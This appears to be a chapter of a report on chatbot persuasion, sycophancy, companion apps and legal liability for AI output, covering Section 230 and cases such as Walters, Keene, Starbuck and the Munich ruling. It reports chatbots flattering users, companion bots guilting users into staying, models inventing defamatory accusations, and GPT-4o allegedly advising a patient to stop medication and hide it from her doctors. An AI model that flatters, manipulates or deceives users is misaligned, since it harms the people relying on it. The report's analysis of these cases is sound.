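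Cost is a smaller obstacle to persuasion by chatbot than getting people to use one. In 2025 Chen and Kalla, with other researchers, estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of recruiting users, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. They also found that ordinary methods were much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertisements but can't make people talk to a chatbot. Most propaganda campaigns have the same difficulty in finding an audience. A general chatbot that people use every day already has one, so the political slant of a popular assistant may matter more than a chatbot a campaign builds for itself.

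Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another model guessed the recipient's age, sex, politics and other traits from that person's earlier posts.

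When someone on the forum changes their mind, they award the commenter a "delta". In a draft that they never formally published, the Zurich researchers reported that between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned one, depending on the method, compared with about 3% of comments by ordinary users. Tailored comments did barely better than untailored ones. This is useful evidence that AI can persuade people who weren't paid to take part in a study. However, users of this forum have asked for counterarguments, and 3% is a low standard because many human comments there are hasty.

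The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained that it broke their rule against undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, that they had read every comment before posting it and that the subject was important enough to justify the study. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team dropped its plans to publish.

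The dispute resembles the one over Facebook's emotion experiment, with the further objection that the Zurich team invented people with painful histories and used them to win arguments. Facebook had hidden genuine posts, which users could still find on their friends' pages. Other researchers had studied persuasion on the same forum without deceiving anyone, by collecting old posts and comparing AI replies with human ones.

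### Talking people out of false beliefs

A chatbot that argues back can also do good. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

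Most believers have some particular detail that they think the experts ignored. An article about the moon landings can't anticipate every reader's doubts, but the chatbot could respond to the detail each believer raised. The effect may have lasted because a believer who learns that the detail was wrong has lost a reason for the belief, while a voter keeps hearing new arguments from both parties. Still, later experiments found that chatbots can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on who writes the chatbot's instructions.

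*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that conversations that surprise people can also reduce hostility between political parties. The study treats its immediate results as an upper limit on lasting change, and warns that committed partisans may be unlikely to seek out such conversations. People who want to hear that the other party is wicked can find a chatbot that agrees, or prompt an ordinary one to say so.

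### Flattery

Chatbots can influence people without anyone intending it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them, even when they are wrong. It arises partly because developers fine-tune models on people's preferences between replies. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with them to a correct one.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose people prefer the flattering reply in 55% of comparisons. A common method gives that reply a reward that is higher by

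ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2.

If training runs to its limit, it multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.2/β), where β is a number the developer sets to keep the model close to its starting point. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that flattered users half the time before training would do so about 88% of the time afterward, even though people only slightly preferred flattery.

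In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised plainly bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

The milder form is common. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 49% more often than people did. In their experiments, people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot. Those given a flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, but they rated it as better and more trustworthy and were more willing to use it again. In a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues, people who talked about politics with a flattering chatbot became more extreme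 and more certain, and they thought the chatbot was unbiased.

The closest precedent is a social media feed tuned for engagement. In an experiment on Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that the ranking algorithm favoured posts that were angry or hostile to the other political side, although users did not prefer the political posts it chose. A feed that learns from clicks and a chatbot that learns from approval both give people what they respond to in the moment, which may not be what they would choose on reflection.

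The feed, however, can show an agreeable post only if someone else has written it. If a Harwick resident quarrels with her sister over who should look after their mother, Facebook has nothing to show her about the quarrel unless she posts about it, and then her sister's friends may object. A chatbot can tell her privately, within seconds, that she was right. Anyone who has had a friend who always takes their side knows this harm, but the mechanism is new on the web. Flattery should also be easier to correct than much else that models do, because the developer can change the reward, but developers have a commercial reason to keep it, since users seem to like it and come back for more.

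### Companion chatbots

Some people use chatbots mainly for company. Replika and Character.AI offer characters that act as friends or partners, and many people treat general assistants the same way. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people.

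Some evidence suggests that AI companions help, at least briefly. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. The effects of months of use are harder to determine, because people who are already lonely may be more likely to use a companion.

In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the participants decided how long to use it, so loneliness could have caused the heavier use. The researchers assigned the type of conversation and the kind of voice at random, and found few consistent effects from either.

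A larger trial of 3,532 people, reported by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues in December 2025, comes closer to isolating the cause. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior towards the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of heavy use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social wellbeing. Wanting something more while enjoying it less is typical of dependence, though the study didn't show that the typical user came to serious harm.

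Some of the pressure comes from companies. De Freitas and colleagues also studied 1,200 occasions on which users said goodbye to popular companion apps. In more than a third of these, the chatbot used an emotional appeal to keep the user talking, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. In their experiments, people who received such replies sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, partly because the replies made them curious or angry. Autoplaying videos and endless feeds are also meant to keep people from leaving, but they don't answer a user's goodbye with a personal appeal. Families have also sued chatbot companies over suicides, though individual cases can't show how often chatbots make vulnerable people worse.

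One-sided attachments are older than today's chatbots. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described television viewers who felt that they knew the presenters, and ten years later people confided in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. Compulsive use was also a common complaint about social media. If people lose sleep or spend fewer evenings with friends because of a companion chatbot, the chatbot is amplifying an old harm.

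Losing an AI companion is more plausibly a new harm. In February 2023, Replika's owner stopped its characters from having erotic conversations, and some users said their partner had become a stranger overnight. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about losing the older model that the company restored it for paying customers within days. When a forum or online game closes, people can lose touch with their friends, but those friends still exist and can meet elsewhere. A companion's personality belongs to a company, which can change or withdraw it for everyone at once, and users who depend on it have no other way to reach it.

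Sceptics can fairly reply that grief is an old harm, whatever people grieve for. The case for calling this harm new would be stronger if researchers found that people who lost an AI companion suffered longer or differently than people who lost a favourite game or an online friend. They could study this the next time a company retires a popular model, if they start measuring users' wellbeing before the announcement.

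## Who is liable for what the machine says

If a chatbot wrongly says that a Harwick firm neglected the footbridge, the firm has no human author to sue, but it can try suing the company that runs the chatbot. In the United States, search engines and social networks have usually defeated such lawsuits under a 1996 law that protects them only from claims about other people's words. Much of the legal argument over chatbots is therefore about whether their output counts as the company's words or someone else's.

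### Prodigy and Section 230

American libel law has long treated newspapers and bookshops differently. A newspaper answers for everything it prints, while a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a book was defamatory. In 1991 a federal judge compared the online service CompuServe to a bookshop, because it did not review what people posted. Its rival Prodigy advertised itself as suitable for families and removed offensive messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a Prodigy message board. The brokerage sued Prodigy, and in 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it moderated its boards. (Stratton Oakmont's founder later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

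After this ruling, the safest policy for an online service was to moderate nothing. Chris Cox, a Republican congressman at the time, called this a perverse incentive in a later essay for the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2022). In 1995 he and the Democrat Ron Wyden introduced a bill to reverse it. According to EFF's *Section 230* (2019), the bill's main sentence became part of the telecommunications law Congress passed the next year. Under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

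The courts soon gave this sentence a very broad meaning. In April 1995 somebody posted a fake advertisement on the online service AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the phone number of a Seattle man, Kenneth Zeran. He was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the advertisement, but new ones appeared. Zeran argued that AOL was at least like a bookshop that had been warned about a book. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled against him, reasoning that if complaints could make services liable, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. Since then, American platforms have generally been able to ignore complaints about defamatory posts. Copyright is an exception, because Section 230 doesn't cover it and hosts have to take down infringing files to keep their protection.

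The protection also ends when a service helps to make the content. The statute, in the National Security Archive's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for the "creation or development" of information as a provider of it. Many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of Roommates.com, a site for finding shared housing. Section 230 protected the site when users wrote discriminatory preferences in an open text box, but not when its own search system filtered listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether someone had children.

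### A link, a post, a summary and an invention

If the wrongly named firm in Harwick were American and sued under this law, it would almost certainly lose a case over a search link to the *Courier*'s article, because the reporter wrote the words. Small changes to the text by the search engine wouldn't help the firm. One man complained that Google's extract from a web page made it look as if he had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. An appeals court found that Google had only removed spaces and altered the font, which did not make it responsible for the meaning.

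The law is less certain when a platform recommends a post. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook when its algorithm suggested material from Hamas to users. But in 2024 the Third Circuit allowed a claim against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl, who had attempted a dangerous challenge after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of it. The court reasoned that choosing videos for a particular user was TikTok's own expression, even though TikTok had not made the video. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes both cases.

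An AI summary falls between a link and a new statement. If it repeats the *Courier*'s original mistake, Google can argue that the false information came from the newspaper. But if the *Courier* wrote that the firm bid for the maintenance contract and the summary says the firm won it, Google's software added the harmful part. Two lawsuits that began in June 2026 allege that AI summaries overstated accusations in published documents. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted them as the eighth and ninth American libel claims over AI output, and noted that newspapers often face the same complaint.

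The statute's definition of software tools includes those that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which sounds much like summarising. But a tool can do all this and still help create the information it displays. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, saying that AI that writes poetry and polemics goes beyond such tasks, according to GZERO Media.

The firm's case against the company behind the chatbot would be easiest to make if the chatbot had invented the accusation, because the company could not then say that another provider, such as a newspaper or a Facebook user, had supplied the information.

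### Whose words a model produces

Cox thinks Section 230 does not protect ChatGPT when it creates unlawful content. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes him and the law professor Jess Miers, who says that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, so the developers are at least partly the creators of the output. In 2023, however, she had argued that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT.

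The argument for protection is that a model depends entirely on others. It learned from text other people wrote, produces nothing until a user prompts it, and applies the same process to every subject. Two federal trial courts accepted similar reasoning about autocomplete, holding that a suggested search term shows only that other websites and users have connected a person's name with that term.

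That reasoning fits a list of popular searches better than it fits a sentence. "Harwick bridge rust" is a phrase people have typed, whereas "the firm failed to replace the bolts" is a claim about the firm. People also learn to write from other people's text, and the Daily Journal cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that this has never excused a person who assembles those words into a libel. The companies have a better argument when the user's prompt supplies the falsehood. If the rival tells a chatbot to write that the firm neglected the bridge, it would be odd to treat the chatbot company as the only author of that statement.

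American courts had not settled by August 2026 whether Section 230 protects companies from liability for what their generative AI produces, but companies seem to have limited confidence in the defence. Character.AI did not use it in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, according to Fortune (2025), and Google did not rely on it when it asked a Delaware judge to dismiss a libel case in 2026. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, also describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at an early stage.

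If a chatbot's answers are the company's own speech, the company may be able to claim constitutional free speech protection, but it can't easily also say that the words belong to somebody else. A company that loses Section 230 protection can still win the case, because the injured person has to prove libel.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The first such case to reach a decision arose in 2023, when the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. In ChatGPT's summary, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money as its treasurer. Walters had never been its treasurer, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in January 2024 Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*).

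OpenAI won in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. Judge Cason gave three main reasons:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, it had told him that it couldn't open the document, and OpenAI's warnings said that answers could be wrong. Riehl did not believe the accusation either.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
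- He had not shown that the answer did him any harm.

The Taiwanese site 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026) had found no report of an appeal by November 15, 2026.

The ruling is less useful to AI companies than it first appears. In Walters, only one person was known to have read the chatbot's output, and he was unusually well placed to doubt it. A woman who asks a chatbot about a builder she might hire may have no such reason to doubt the answer, and she may never tell the builder why she chose someone else.

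### Keene and Starbuck

Google tried to use the Walters decision against James Keene, an author who once helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer while in prison on a drug charge. In 2025, searches for his net worth and whether he was alive allegedly produced AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence, in one case for murdering three women. The overviews linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain these claims.

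On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed the case to continue on three of four statements. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), he thought an ordinary Google search was very different from Riehl's use of ChatGPT, because people search Google for facts and many have no reason to check the linked page. Pew's finding that users rarely click the links in AI summaries supports this view. Google said every overview carries a warning, but Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed none, so the judge left that dispute for later.

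Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued Google over a much longer list of statements. He says its chatbots invented sexual assault allegations, a criminal record and a former wife, among other things. The Delaware judge's July 24 opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements from August to October 2025. Google did not argue that any of them were true, but argued that Starbuck had not shown who read them, had not shown deliberate or reckless falsehood, and had not properly alleged damage.

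Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments, but at this stage of a Delaware case, Starbuck's version of events only had to be possible. Part of that version came from the chatbot, which allegedly told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately designed it to damage him. Google pointed out that Starbuck was calling the chatbot a habitual liar while asking the court to believe it. Adams would not rule out the chatbot's statements without evidence. They are still weak evidence, because a model that can invent a criminal record can also invent a number of users or a claim about its own design.

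Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, which settled in August 2025 and made him an adviser on political bias in AI. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* reports that most American defamation cases about AI have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before a judge has written anything substantial about the law. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says a Google AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, so its case may be a better test of damages than Walters was. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late.

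### Fault when nobody wrote the statement

American public figures have to prove "actual malice", which means that whoever was responsible knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. When the defendant is a company, they have to prove this about particular people there. That is difficult even with a newspaper, where somebody wrote and edited the article. It is harder with a model, because the engineers who trained it probably never knew it would mention Starbuck.

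Suppose a company's chatbot gives a billion answers a day, and one in ten million falsely accuses a real person. The company can predict about 100 false accusations tomorrow, but not whom they will concern. Walters argued that OpenAI was reckless because it knew that ChatGPT invented things. The Georgia court wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false, and there was none.

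A complaint changes this, because somebody at the company then knows about a specific falsehood. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements. Keene says he complained three times in 2025, and that Google apologised and blamed its AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he amended his claim in October, alleging that AI Overviews still contained false statements about him in late September 2026, including that he had been a "drug-dealing kingpin". Zeran's complaint to AOL made no legal difference, but a complaint may be the best evidence available to someone suing an AI company.

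In June 2026 an overview allegedly repeated one of the 2025 statements, that Keene was serving a life sentence in North Carolina, but the other 2026 statements he lists were worded differently. AOL could delete the advertisement Zeran complained about, whereas Google can block one sentence about Keene and still produce another with much the same meaning. A court will therefore have to decide how much Google must do to prevent such statements.

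Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm.

Suppose one in 100,000 answers about named people contains a damaging false claim, and each such claim does $2,000 of damage on average. The expected damage is then 2 cents per answer. A program that checks each answer against its sources for half a cent and catches half the false claims would prevent a cent of damage per answer, so it would be worth using. If only one answer in a million contained such a claim, the program would prevent a tenth of a cent of damage and wouldn't be worth its cost. A court would need real numbers, and the companies have most of them.

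### Munich and the autocomplete ruling

In January 2026, people who searched Google for a German publishing business together with a word for fraud saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and linked the business to subscription scams. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the business. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

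PPC Land describes three grounds for treating the overview as Google's own words. The overview summarised the material in its own language and structure, and it contained claims found in none of the linked pages. The publishers would also have had nobody to sue if Google were not responsible, because the owners of those pages had never made the claims.

German courts had been more lenient with autocomplete. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a businessman whose name Google completed with "Scientology" and "fraud". It accepted that the suggestions were Google's own content but required Google to check them only after someone had complained. In 2018 it held that search engines need not check linked pages in advance, reasoning that people could hardly use the internet without search engines.

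The Munich judges thought that neither decision protected an AI Overview. An overview answers the user's question, whereas autocomplete only suggests one. People can navigate the web with ordinary links, so they could do without the overview. Google also can't claim that it has no way to check an overview, since it can compare the text with the sources it draws on. The court left open whether Google would have been liable without a complaint, because the publishers had complained and then seen a similar text again.

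Judge Durkin in Illinois and the judges in Munich applied different law, but both courts thought that someone who reads a complete, confident answer has little reason to open the links. The Munich court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every overview.

The court rejected some of the publishers' claims. It did not consider the statement that they worked with a debt collector damaging enough to require Google to prove it true. It also refused to ban an accusation that readers might infer from the overview but that the overview had not made.

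Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a convergence among German courts. A Hamburg court applied the law of personal reputation to a statement a chatbot had made up in September 2025, and a court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law in May 2026. It may be a little early to call this a convergence, because these are lower courts. Google said it would appeal the Munich decision, according to Security Management, and the Federal Court of Justice can consider the Hamm case.

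### Chatbots as defective products

Defamation law protects people described in a chatbot's output, but it does little for users who are harmed. Their families have mostly turned to product liability, the law that covers defective goods such as faulty brakes. American manufacturers can be liable for a defective product even if they were careful, so families can sue without proving what an engineer knew.

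In October 2024, in the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to one of the service's characters. Garcia argued that the company had released a dangerous product to children without adequate safeguards or warnings. The company replied that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

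In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in claims about its design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not in claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

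Judge Conway's distinction comes from older law about books. In 1991 an American appeals court ruled against two people who had become severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court treated the physical book as a product, but not the information in it. A chatbot is harder to divide this way. The lack of an age check is clearly part of its design. Bad advice looks more like the encyclopedia's text, but it also results from training that the developer designed. For example, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users comes partly from the rewards that developers choose for training.

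Later lawsuits will test the distinction. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the design of ChatGPT and its failure to warn. In May 2026 a family sued over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it (Brown, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, 2026). Other claims concern medical advice. A pastor says that ChatGPT's reassurance led him to delay treatment until he had a severe pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, alleged that before her death GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026).

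These are allegations, and the families will also have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. A company can point to a user's illness, other people's conduct or its own warnings. But a chat log is unusually detailed evidence of what the product did, whereas someone who blamed a website in 2005 might have had trouble proving that the victim ever read it.

### The social media addiction cases

Lawyers who sue social networks have moved towards product law too, largely to avoid Section 230. An early success concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. Three young men died in a high-speed crash in 2017, shortly after one of them opened it. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let their parents sue because the claim was about the filter Snap had built, not about anyone's message.

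In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied the same idea to entire apps. A 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child, and blamed features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. Meta argued that her problems had other causes and that Section 230 barred claims that were really about other people's posts. The judge allowed claims about the companies' design choices but told jurors not to hold the companies liable for what users had posted. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the woman $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%.

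A platform's design and its posts are harder to separate in practice than in the judge's instructions. Endless scrolling would keep hardly anyone on Instagram if every post were dull, so the posts and the design cause the harm together. This objection is much weaker for a companion chatbot, because the company supplies both the design and the words.

Meta and TikTok asked the Ninth Circuit to stop some similar cases early, but on August 10, 2026, the court refused to hear the appeal, so more than 3,000 lawsuits can go ahead. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) explains that the court treated Section 230 as a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument before trial must therefore usually wait until the case ends to appeal.

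The court did not decide that Meta was liable, or that Section 230 gave it no defence. But a defence that is available only after years of litigation is much less useful, particularly to a small company. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that hosts will take down lawful posts to avoid the expense, as the judges in Zeran's case feared. This concern is serious for small forums but less so for AI companies, which could avoid some lawsuits by changing what their own models write. The ruling also affects AI companies, because several of the largest are based in California.

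### Grok's sexual images

In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to remove or change the women's clothes. Grok posted the resulting images as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January, X restricted the feature to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

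People had made fake sexual images for decades, and by 2023 many websites offered to "undress" a photograph. Usually one company ran the tool and another hosted the picture, so each could blame the other or the user. xAI, however, owned both Grok and X, and Grok's own account published the images. The user who requested an image was responsible too, but under Section 230 more than one party can count as a creator of the same content.

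Hosts usually argue that they can't inspect everything strangers upload. X had less need to find these images afterwards, because its owner could have stopped Grok from making them. The Take It Down Act, which became American law in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but gave them until May 2026 to comply. Even once in force, a removal rule does little to stop a program from quickly making more images.

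Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sued the company in January over images of her. Her lawyers called Grok an unsafe product, the same approach Garcia had taken. Britain's media regulator and the European Commission also opened investigations that month.

### Bills in Congress and the new European rules

American politicians have proposed rules for both problems. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but it did not pass. Reason's article on the 1996 law opposes such a blanket exclusion, because users may deliberately get round reasonable safeguards and smaller companies may withdraw useful tools. In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. The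 bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

The European Union has already changed its law. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true. These rules could help injured people considerably when only the developer can examine the model.

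The directive would not help the firm in Harwick, even if the town were in the EU, because it compensates only natural persons and does not cover damage to reputation. The firm would have to rely on defamation or competition law, as the publishers in Munich did.

Someone who follows a chatbot's dangerous medical advice has a stronger claim, but an older ruling may weaken it. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a painful skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the false advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also says that information is not a product. An AI company can argue that its chatbot's answer is only information, like the newspaper column. A patient can reply that faulty software, rather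 than a person, produced the answer.
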